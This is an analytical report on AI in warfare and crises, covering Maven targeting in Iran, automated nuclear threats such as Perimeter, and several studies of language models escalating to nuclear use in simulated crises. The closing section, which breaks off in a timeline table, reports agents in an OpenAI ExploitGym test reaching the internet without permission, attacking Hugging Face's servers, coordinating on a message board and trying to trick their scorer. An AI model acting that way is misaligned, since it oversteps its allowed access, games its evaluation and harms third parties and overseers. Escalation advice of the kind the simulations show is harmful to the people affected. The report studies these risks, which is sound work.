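American forces used AI-assisted targeting on a large scale in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Their Maven Smart System combines satellite images, sensor data and intelligence, suggests targets and offers commanders ways to attack them. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) cites a CSIS estimate that the American campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks.

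These numbers cannot show whether human review was a formality. Five hundred targets a day is about 21 an hour, which one or two officers could handle if each check took three minutes. If a proper review took four hours of work, the same pace would require 250 people working eight-hour shifts. Analysts had also prepared many targets before the war, so the number struck in a day does not show how quickly anyone reviewed them.

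Staff numbers are a more worrying sign. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research on the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, where 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. This is more efficient, but some of the people who were no longer needed might have noticed mistakes.

In a statement quoted by NDTV, the Pentagon claims that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Newsmax reports that the Pentagon declined to comment on how well Maven had performed in Iran. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems mostly worked as programmed but that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. None of these accounts gives the number of reviewers, the time they had or the share of targets they refused, which would be the best evidence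 of whether they were checking.

Initial reports said that Israeli officers had only seconds to approve targets from Lavender, an AI system used in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong, and they attribute Lavender's use instead to the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. In that case, the important decision came before any individual review, when commanders decided how much uncertainty to tolerate.

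Independent evidence on whether Maven reduces harm to civilians comes from early American use of AI in Somalia. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm there increased after the technology arrived, and found no evidence that AI had reduced it. The timing alone does not prove that AI caused the increase, and the system has changed a great deal since then.

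The best-documented failure in Iran is the American strike on Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, beside a Revolutionary Guard compound, which killed more than 150 people. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. Former military officials and other sources quoted in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) instead blamed outdated information that people had compiled, probably for a target list built up over decades. Most of these sources are anonymous and some may want to protect the reputation of military AI, so their account is not an independent finding.

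If they are right, the reviewers did not lack time. According to Albergotti, people normally review such targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and public sources listed the school, but reviewers working from the old information had little reason to doubt it. More time with the same file probably would not have helped, but software that compared new images with old ones might have caught the change.

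## How slow approval and automated threats affect bargaining

Approval rules also affect what an opponent expects. If an opponent knows that a government needs a week to decide, it can plan to finish an attack within three days. It may not attack at all if it believes that nobody in that government can stop a nuclear response.

### Grabs that finish before the answer

A fait accompli is a limited gain that a state simply takes, hoping that its opponent will accept the loss instead of escalating to reverse it. The political scientist Dan Altman found in *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (2017) that since 1918 states have seized territory from each other far more often than they have obtained it by threats.

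Slow approval by the defender can help a state that is seizing territory. While its troops are still advancing, the defender can block their way and leave them to decide whether to shoot. If approval comes only after they have dug in, the defender has to start the fighting to get the territory back.

An alliance that needs consensus may be especially slow. NATO has 32 members and takes joint decisions by consensus, so one government can hold up the rest. Suppose each member has a 98% chance of agreeing to a response within two days, and each decides independently. Then:

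chance that all 32 agree in time = 0.98^32 ≈ 52%

If each member's readiness is 97%, the chance of a response falls to 38%. An invader that would gain as much from a successful grab as it would lose from a fight should invade when the chance of a response is below 50%. A drop of one percentage point in each member's readiness would be enough to change its decision.

This calculation understates NATO's ability to deter an attack. Governments consult each other and often follow the largest members, so their decisions are not independent. An invader would also lose far more in a war with NATO than it would gain by seizing a border district. If the loss is nine times the gain, the invader can expect to benefit only when the chance of a response is below 10%. Members can also act without waiting for the alliance. Article 5 of NATO's founding treaty commits each of them to take "such action as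 it deems necessary", and British troops stationed in Estonia would not need 31 other governments' permission to defend themselves.

A late response can still reverse a seizure of territory. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in April 1982, and Britain retook them in June. In 1999 Pakistan moved troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, near Kargil, and hoped that its nuclear weapons would make India accept the change. India fought back and Pakistan withdrew. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), a study of automated nuclear threats, reports that sceptics of nuclear threats treat Kargil as a failed attempt at blackmail. But hundreds of people died in each conflict, and a defender able to block the first troops might have avoided the fighting.

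One remedy is to approve a limited response in advance (pre-delegation) and keep slower approval for anything larger. The local commander then has to judge whether an incursion is an invasion or a lost patrol.

### The threat that leaves something to chance

An opponent may doubt that anyone would ever approve carrying out a nuclear threat. In 1954 the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, announced a policy of "massive retaliation", which threatened general nuclear war even over minor aggression against American allies. Schelling objected, as Dan Reiter describes in the *Introduction* (2025) to his book *Untied Hands*, that the policy left the United States to choose between suicide and surrender, and that an opponent could reasonably expect it to choose surrender.

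Schelling's solution was for a government to commit itself in advance, leaving "as little room as possible for judgment or discretion" in carrying out the threat. It could also create a risk of war that it did not fully control, which he called a threat that leaves something to chance. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of their study, retells his example of two mountain climbers on one rope. If one threatens to jump, the other has little reason to believe him, because both would die. But if he moves closer to the edge, he might slip, and the other may give in to get him to move back.

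Suppose a nuclear war would cost each side 1,000, and giving in would cost the target 10. If q is the chance of war, the target should give in when:

q × 1,000 > 10, or q > 1%

If the threatening side would lose 30 by backing off, it can accept a risk of war of up to 3%. Any risk between 1% and 3% should therefore make the target give in, although neither side would deliberately start a nuclear war over a stake of 30. If the target would instead lose 40 by giving in, it could hold out until the risk reached 4%, and the threatening side would have to back off first.

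In practice, neither side can measure q, and a risk large enough to frighten an opponent is also a real risk of war. A 2% chance of war in each of 50 crises gives a 64% chance of at least one war.

A computer that launches automatically when an opponent crosses a line would take the idea further. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to throwing the steering wheel out of the window in a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other. Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), on which Schelling advised, has a doomsday machine that works this way.

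### How Perimeter worked

The Soviet Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand, is the closest real example. The author David Hoffman describes it in a passage quoted in Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon*. A 2009 Wired article, quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, adds details about its checks. Together with Schwartz and Horowitz's summary, they give this sequence:

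1. Senior leaders who fear a nuclear attack switch the system on and give advance permission to launch. Duty officers go to a deep bunker.
2. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. If the sensors find them, the system checks its links to the General Staff. If the links work and there are no further signs of attack for a period of probably 15 minutes to an hour, it shuts down.
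4. If the links are dead, the system gives launch authority to whoever is on duty in the bunker.
5. If that person decides to launch, special rockets take off and transmit launch orders to nuclear missiles in their silos.

Accounts differ on how automatic Perimeter was. In most, a person makes the final decision, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes a single man in a hidden bunker with a launch button. RAND, however, calls Perimeter an automated system that allows a launch without oversight from national leaders. RAND also treats a false indication of attack from the system as one of three main paths to inadvertent nuclear war.

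Some of the disagreement arises because sources use the name "Dead Hand" differently. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) presents interviews that a Pentagon contractor held with former officials around the end of the Cold War. In one, Vitalii Kataev, a former Communist Party adviser on the defence industry, used the name for only one of two ways to trigger the command rockets, while other writers use it for the whole system.

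If a person did make the last decision, Perimeter was closer to pre-delegation than to a doomsday machine. It may have given Soviet leaders more time. Two Soviet insiders told Wired that Perimeter's purpose was to keep their own leaders from launching too early in a crisis, according to WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*. A leader who was unsure whether a warning was real could switch the system on and wait, because retaliation no longer depended on his survival. This account is plausible, though people who worked on such weapons had a reason to describe them as safe.

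Secrecy made Perimeter a poor public threat, because a system cannot deter an opponent who does not know it exists. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* reports that when a Wired writer told James Woolsey, a former CIA director, about the system, Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that". A secret system can still reassure the leaders who own it.

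Perimeter may still exist. *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?*, published by Russian Defense Policy, relays a report that Russia has modernised it. The report is based on an interview with Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces. Warrior Maven notes that it is unclear what Yesin meant.

### Whether the United States should build one

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States may need an AI-based automated response system because hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave less time to respond. An attacker might kill American leaders and destroy their communications before anyone could order retaliation. Like pre-delegation, an automated response could reduce the pressure on both sides to strike first, because it would make retaliation certain.

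The main argument against automated threats is that an error in the system could start the war it was meant to prevent. Software can also reflect its designers' fears. *Out of the Loop* gives the example of VRYAN, a Soviet computer program for judging the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials fed it selective data that tended to confirm their suspicions. The program contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise.

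An automated system designed to discourage a first strike could also give an opponent a new target to hack. *Out of the Loop* cites wargames by Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer in which many players who could exploit a weakness in an opponent's nuclear command system did so. In one scenario, 11% to 21% of the groups able to exploit the weakness also launched a nuclear attack.

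One argument in the ChinaTalk discussion is that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command but the United States does not. American submarines already make retaliation likely without one. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams see benefits in using AI for nuclear warning but reject automated launch, saying that "we cannot outsource nuclear decision-making."

### The Estonia experiments

Most arguments for automated systems concern retaliation for a nuclear attack. Schwartz and Horowitz asked whether an aggressor could use an automated system to protect a conquest. They registered their hypotheses in advance and tested them on two samples of the British public and one sample of members of parliament (MPs).

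The scenario is set in 2030, after Russia has invaded Estonia. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version Putin would make the decision, while in the other Russian AI would launch automatically if warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or deployment of strike aircraft. Participants learn that British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed Putin's order and, in the automated version, that the system is on.

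| | First public sample | Second public sample | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Comparison | Between people | Between people | Each MP saw both threats |
| Expected chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | About 39% for both |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower with automation | No significant difference | About 9 points lower with automation |
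| Expected chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference |

In the first sample, 20% of respondents strongly opposed crossing the line under the automated threat, compared with 10.9% when Putin kept control. But 42% to 47% still supported crossing it. For the second sample, Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The automated threat remained more believable, but its effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

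The MPs showed the opposite pattern. Automation reduced their support for crossing the line, by a net of about ten people, but did not make them think nuclear use was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when the threat was automated, or thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The experiment did not test either explanation.

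Schwartz and Horowitz call the overall evidence "somewhat inconsistent" and take the MPs' answers on credibility as a sign that the incentive to automate is limited. Their article for a wider audience, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), says more simply that automated threats are more credible and make people more willing to back down. Only the first public sample clearly showed both effects.

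The evidence that automated threats cause a backlash depends on what they are compared with. In the 2025 preprint, compared with an ambiguous threat that did not explicitly mention nuclear use, automated threats made the public see Russia as more threatening, support more military spending and become less favourable to nuclear disarmament. The published version compares automated threats with equally explicit threats under Putin's control and reports no significant difference on any of the three. The backlash therefore seems to come mainly from making an explicit nuclear threat, though opinions may already have been too strong for automation to change them much.

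Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the fear of accidents could help the threatening side by making the target more anxious to avoid disaster. But giving in makes sense only if it lowers the risk. In the first sample, automation raised the expected chance of nuclear use by about as much when NATO respected the line as when it crossed it. Those answers imply that giving in reduced the risk by about as much as it would have without automation. Giving in could still help if it ended the crisis sooner and Russia then switched the system off.

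### From survey answers to a real crisis

Random assignment makes the public samples good evidence of how people first react to an automated threat, but they are weaker evidence of what a government would do. Participants could not ask Moscow what it meant or consult an ally, and their answers had no consequences. MPs have more influence over policy than the public, but few of them would take part in the actual decision.

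A government would also have more options than supporting or opposing an attack. The threat in the scenario covers missiles and strike aircraft, so NATO might send ground troops or supplies instead. With a fixed trigger, an opponent knows how far it can go without setting it off, which may help it plan a fait accompli of its own.

According to Schwartz and Horowitz, US intelligence agencies at one point during the war in Ukraine put the chance of Russian nuclear use as high as 50% if Russian lines in the south collapsed. The Biden administration set up task forces and simulated possible responses while continuing to send military aid. No government has faced a publicly announced automated nuclear threat in a crisis, so there is no historical evidence on whether a government would react differently to one.

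### Why leaders keep their hands free

Reiter argues that leaders rarely want to make a threat they cannot take back. He accepts that some ways of tying their hands could work, but says leaders avoid them for that reason, since the commitment might drag them into a war they do not want. They prefer to spend resources in advance, which can show they are serious while leaving them free to back down. The survey results are compatible with his argument, because an automated threat could frighten an opponent and still be too dangerous for a leader to make.

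Reiter finds that every alliance treaty since 1945 contains language flexible enough to let members stay out of a war, as NATO's Article 5 does. In two datasets of coercion attempts involving nuclear-armed states, he finds only one partial case, the Cuban missile crisis, in which fear of inadvertent war produced concessions. In *Leaders without Reason and Machines without Souls* (Reiter, 2025), he concludes that no state has let a computer start a war on its own, including the Soviet Union with its Perimeter system.

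This is good evidence about how leaders have behaved, but only a few states have had nuclear weapons, and the technology for automating complex decisions is recent. Reiter also accepts that leaders may tie their hands in narrow circumstances. A leader who feared losing both a war and his life might be in that position.

In a summary of his book *Untied Hands* (Reiter, 2025), Reiter cites then-recent fighting between Iran, Israel and the United States as a case in which all sides controlled escalation. The much larger war of 2026 began deliberately, which fits his view that wars start because somebody wants them. However, restraint in the earlier crisis had not settled the conflict.

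### Why an opponent may not believe it

If leaders dislike giving up control, an opponent has reason to doubt a leader who claims to have given it up. Leaders who want to make an automated threat give up the least control by announcing the system and secretly keeping a way to stop it.

Schwartz and Horowitz reply that the claim only has to be possible. Suppose an opponent puts the chance of a launch at 5% if a person decides and 95% if a machine does. If it thinks there is only a 10% chance that the machine is really in control, then:

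chance of a launch = 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 5% = 14%

Even an unlikely claim nearly triples the expected risk. A leader might make the claim more believable with a demonstration, or with public statements that would be embarrassing to abandon.

A demonstration can show that a system is able to launch a missile, but it cannot prove that the system will be switched on next week or that nobody can override it. Letting foreign inspectors examine the code would expose it to hacking, and engineers could change it after the inspectors left. Promises to keep people in control are hard to check for similar reasons. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* points out that the "human in the loop" principle has no accountability mechanisms.

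The most dangerous case is a real automated system that an opponent takes for a bluff. The opponent crosses the line expecting a person to hesitate, and the system launches its missiles. A secret override could prevent the launch, but only if somebody noticed the opponent's mistake and used the override in time.

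## What AI models do when they make decisions in simulated crises

The automated threats in Schwartz and Horowitz's experiments had a fixed trigger. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, instead choose an action by generating text, and may answer the same question differently the next time. Since 2024, researchers have let them run imaginary countries in crises, and some of these studies offer evidence on whether a deadline makes the models more aggressive.

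### The first simulations

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of one model play eight nations for 14 simulated days. Elbaum and Panter (2025) describe the design in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*. Each nation had its own history and goals and chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. Simulations began with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack, and the researchers ran each scenario ten times. They scored actions for escalation, giving the most peaceful ones −2 and a nuclear attack 60, so one nuclear attack offset 30 of the most peaceful actions.

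The five models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2. All sometimes escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and none de-escalated over the 14 days. GPT-4-Base escalated most and was the only one not trained with human feedback, a method that rewards the answers people prefer. This fits the idea that such training makes models less likely to escalate, but the evidence comes from only one model.

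In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a wargame between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises the result by saying that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) quotes the study's own milder wording, that responses "can be more aggressive" and change a good deal with the scenario. The comparison with people is valuable because none of the 2026 studies described below has one.

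### Payne's tournament

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had three newer models play leaders of rival nuclear powers: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One country had more and better nuclear weapons, and the other had a much larger army.

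On every turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the intention. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's move before choosing its own.

Payne adapted the 30 possible actions from Kahn's ladder. There were eight concessions, a return to the starting positions, 11 diplomatic, economic or conventional measures, and ten nuclear ones. Payne gave the models a description of each action but not its numerical value, which was 450 for a single tactical nuclear strike, 850 for a threat to destroy cities, and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war.

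The side that chose the higher action on the escalation ladder gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game. Each action from the first nuclear threat upward had a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that raised it by one to three rungs. Only the side that had the accident knew the increase was unintended.

### What changed when games had a deadline

Nine of the games could run for 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won.

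| | Open-ended games | Games with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2: median of its highest action in each game | 175 | 900 |
| GPT-5.2: average action | 78 | 200 |
| GPT-5.2: games in which it reached 450 or more | 17% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2: wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4: average action | 187 | 198 |
| Claude Sonnet 4: wins against other models | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
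| Gemini 3 Flash: average action | 183 | 180 |
| Gemini 3 Flash: wins against other models | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

An action worth 175 moves tactical nuclear weapons forward, while 900 falls between a threat to destroy cities and a final warning before doing so. Only GPT-5.2 changed much with a deadline, as the other two models were already aggressive without one. Claude's win rate fell mostly because of the change in GPT-5.2. Claude won all three open-ended games against GPT-5.2 and lost all three with a deadline.

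On the last turn of one game, GPT-5.2 was behind. It wrote that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", then chose a limited nuclear strike and won. In another game, Claude needed about one more point with two turns left. GPT-5.2's earlier restraint had led opponents to expect more of it, and Claude took it for weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won.

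Payne cautions that he cannot fully isolate the effect of time, because each deadline belonged to a particular scenario. Some of the scenarios also push players towards using nuclear weapons. In one, both sides are told that whoever hesitates faces annihilation and that success requires decisive nuclear action. In another, players are told that all options must be considered, despite the nuclear taboo, because defeat means the end of the nation.

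The clearest case is a race for mineral deposits, which has a 15-turn deadline and no such language. GPT-5.2 peaked at 450 and 725 in its two games there, compared with 125 to 450 in open-ended games. This suggests that the deadline had some effect of its own, but two games are very few. According to an appendix, GPT-5.2 stayed restrained in the first-strike scenario in early rounds, when nothing enforced the deadline. That would be a better comparison, but Payne's list of open-ended games does not include the scenario, and he does not say how many such games there were.

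Chance is a less likely explanation. If GPT-5.2's six wins had been spread at random across its 12 games against other models, there would be a 3% chance that none came in the four open-ended games. The pattern deserves more doubt than that figure suggests, because Payne examined many patterns and this one is the most striking.

A deadline in a game also rules out retaliation after the last turn, whereas an opponent in a real crisis can still retaliate after a deadline passes. Suppose a nuclear strike gains a player three points of territory but provokes retaliation that loses it five points on the next turn. Striking in the middle of the game loses two points overall, but striking on the last turn gains three because the game ends before the opponent can respond. A player that calculates well should therefore hold back until the end and then strike, even if it has plenty of time to think.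 Half of the deadline games ended within two turns of the deadline, which fits this explanation.

Payne suggests that training with human feedback gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation, but that the prospect of certain defeat could still lead it to escalate. He acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this.

### What the 95% figure counts

The study became known for its 95% figure. Tom's Hardware's headline, *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games*, is typical, and Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) quotes Payne as saying that "nuclear use was near-universal". King's College London's own announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applies the figure to threats and displays in its headline but to tactical nuclear use in a quotation from Payne.

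In 20 of the 21 games both sides made nuclear threats or displays, and in 20 of 21 at least one side reached 450, the level of a tactical strike. The paper gives both figures as 95%. These are shares of games, so a game with one strike counts the same as a game with ten, and they don't show how often a model chooses to launch nuclear weapons. According to *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, even the most aggressive model chose actions at or above 450 at most 11% of the time.

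The count of games may also be too high. Threats to destroy cities score 850 or more, so a game can pass 450 without anyone using a weapon. Payne mentions three occasions when a side made such a threat without the full effects of nuclear war.

Three games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of the first-strike scenario. GPT-5.2 never chose it, but in two games accidents raised its actions from 725 and 950 to 1,000, which meant all-out war and ended the games at once. The LessWrong post counts 46 accidents across the tournament and objects that they could only make actions more severe, and that the published totals for each model include them.

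This objection weakens the claims about all-out war much more than the finding about deadlines. Replacing those two peaks with the actions GPT-5.2 had chosen lowers its median under a deadline from 900 to about 790, which is still far above 175. Other accidents may also have raised some of the remaining peaks.

### Why no model conceded

No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting positions, which made up about 7% of choices. Payne calls this "somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may have made concessions hard to choose, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

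The game's rules offer a simpler explanation. A side that chose a milder action than its opponent lost territory, and no concession could lead to a settlement. Several scenarios also included warnings that backing down would drive away allies or invite new challenges. The models therefore had little reason to try to make peace, though they may also have been poor at it.

Nuclear threats did not usually make opponents concede either. After one side made a nuclear threat or took any more severe nuclear action, the other chose a milder action only 25% of the time. These games therefore gave little support to Schelling's idea that a shared risk of disaster can make one side back down, though the players had no lives or cities to lose.

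Language models do propose compromises when a test allows them. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave models a choice between cooperating with an arms control agreement and refusing. A small follow-up added the option "None of the above". The models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and each time they suggested cooperating under certain conditions.

### Newer tests

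That benchmark is much larger than Payne's tournament. Jensen and colleagues, at CSIS and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation. In each, the model chooses one option from a short list. They changed the country and added sentences to make 9,514 prompts, then gave each prompt to eight models five times, for about 380,000 answers.

In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers. ERNIE 4.5 had the lowest share and GLM-4.7 the highest, and both are Chinese models. Almost all of these answers were threats. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. Jensen and colleagues worry that a tool that suggests nuclear threats this often could make such threats seem normal.

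The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The share of nuclear choices averaged 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. Elbaum and Panter summarise an earlier benchmark of general escalation, by Jensen and others, in which models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain. The effect of the country therefore seems to depend on the test.

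Touchent tested nine models in a game that strongly favours a nuclear launch. Two imaginary countries compete for a resource over ten rounds. The first nine rounds are fixed, and the model advises one country on the last move. Only that country has nuclear weapons, so a launch guarantees victory without risk of retaliation. The prompt says that the leadership expects to win and never mentions civilians or ethics. Each model faced the choice 90 times, 30 each with its country losing, level and winning.

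| Launches when the prompt was in English | Losing | Level | Winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Every column shows the last round, so the deadline cannot explain the differences between them. GPT-5.2 launched even when it was about to win without doing so, while Claude Opus 4.6 launched only when it would otherwise lose. In Payne's games too, the deadline may have mattered mainly because it made a losing position final.

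GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies, with very different results:

| | What GPT-5.2 faced | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One question about a crisis, no stated deadline | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Payne, open-ended games | A nuclear-armed opponent, up to 40 turns | Reached 450 or more in 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline games | A nuclear-armed opponent, 12 to 20 turns | Reached 450 or more in every game |
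| Touchent | Last round, no possible retaliation | Launched in every run in English |

These percentages count different things, but a fixed tendency to use nuclear weapons cannot explain a gap this wide. The set-up of the simulation probably affects the results more than the choice of model does. To predict how a system would behave, a government would have to test it with the prompts, rules and information it would use in practice.

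### Making models less aggressive

Elbaum and Panter, of the Council on Foreign Relations think tank, repeated the neutral version of the 2024 simulation with a small model, Mistral-7B. They changed either the wording of the prompt or the temperature, which controls how random the output is.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
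| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| About 50 words of advice from research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Instruction to think privately about balancing goals and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to think privately about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The original version produced about six nuclear actions across the ten simulations, and adding the de-escalation instruction reduced this to none. Escalation scores still rose over the 14 days under every method, but with either the lowest temperature or the de-escalation instruction, they were about 40% lower on the last day than in the original version.

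A low temperature makes a model choose its most likely answer more often. If pᵢ is the chance of option i at temperature 1, then at temperature T:

chance of option i = pᵢ^(1/T) ÷ (sum of p^(1/T) over all options)

If a model waits 60% of the time, attacks with conventional weapons 30% of the time and uses nuclear weapons 10% of the time, lowering its temperature to 0.5 reduces its chance of nuclear use to 2%. For a model that waits 25% of the time, attacks conventionally 35% and uses nuclear weapons 40%, the same change raises the chance of nuclear use to 46%. These figures are approximate because real models choose word by word. Lowering the temperature makes rare choices rarer, but it would not prevent launches by GPT-5.2 in Touchent's game, where launching was already the model's usual answer.

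Elbaum and Panter tested one small model, Mistral-7B, in one scenario, which is too little evidence to support their conclusion that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They expected Mistral-7B to be a hard case because its developer had done little to train it against harmful output, but a larger model might respond differently to the same instructions. All eight nations in a simulation received the same treatment, so each faced calmer opponents, which a government that restrained only its own system could not count on. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 held back against more aggressive opponents and lost every time. Elbaum and Panter also did not measure whether the calmer nations achieved their goals.

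Small changes to a prompt can make some models more aggressive too. Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. The share of nuclear answers rose by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and by about 4 points for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7. The other five models showed no significant change.

Language had a much larger effect on some models in Touchent's game. When the country was winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 53% to 13%. Claude Sonnet's rate with the English prompt rose to 93% when Touchent added an instruction to write out all reasoning in English, but was 37% when the instruction was to reason in Japanese. Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on victims, which may explain the difference, but Touchent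 could not inspect the training data. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93% of runs in every language, so switching to Japanese is not a general safeguard.

### A deadline is different from machine speed

Payne's deadlines were set in turns, with no time limit on each turn. The models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, or roughly 2,400 per turn for the two sides together, and went through the same steps on the last turn as on the first. GPT-5.2 escalated because it was running out of moves, not because it had too little time to reason. Human leaders in a short crisis may also lose the chance to check facts or consult others.

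None of these studies tests the risk of a flash war, because none included a person trying to intervene or varied how quickly the models had to answer. Touchent limited the amount of reasoning to save money, but kept the limit the same throughout.

The deadline result could still matter for a slow decision. A staff officer who writes "we must act by noon" in a request for options may get more aggressive advice than one who leaves it out. But if the officer omits a real deadline, the model might recommend something that takes two days. The officer could ask with and without the deadline and compare the answers.

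### When a model advises a person

Militaries are more likely to use language models as advisers than as commanders. In the studies by Touchent and by Jensen and colleagues, models recommend actions, but no person receives the advice or decides whether to follow it. Jensen and colleagues propose studying how people respond to such advice in future research, along with collecting experts' answers to the same scenarios. Experiments with aircraft identification, such as those by Horowitz and Kahn, show that people sometimes accept wrong advice from a machine. Those results may not apply to choosing a response to an invasion, because the task is different and a leader would normally have other advisers.

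Unstable answers are a particular problem when a model gives advice, because the person consulting it can choose which answer to report. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20% of runs, an officer who asks five times has a 67% chance of seeing that recommendation at least once. An officer who already favours a threat could pass only that answer to the leader. Showing the leader all five answers would reveal how much the advice varies.

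The LessWrong post suggests letting AI veto people's decisions to escalate but never start an escalation, which would rule out a launch by the AI itself. But a system that changes its answer from run to run would block some dangerous orders and let others through, and it might also veto an urgently needed response.

All these results describe particular model versions, and developers have already released newer ones. Payne says 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding. The larger benchmark has far more data, but it covers only single decisions, so it cannot show how two models would escalate or de-escalate in response to each other over many turns.

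## How approval and delay worked in the AI developers' incidents of 2026

The simulated crises involved no staff who could notice what a model was doing and switch it off. AI developers have such staff, but in July 2026 OpenAI took nine days to discover that its AI agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. An AI agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser.

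The attack grew out of a test in which OpenAI used a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. It published its *Incident Technical Report* on 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside investigation the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which tests AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to trick the automated scorer.

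| Date in 2026 (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym run, which continues |
| 4 to 7 July | Agent activity crashes an internal server. Staff find the intrusion, rebuild the server and resume the tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
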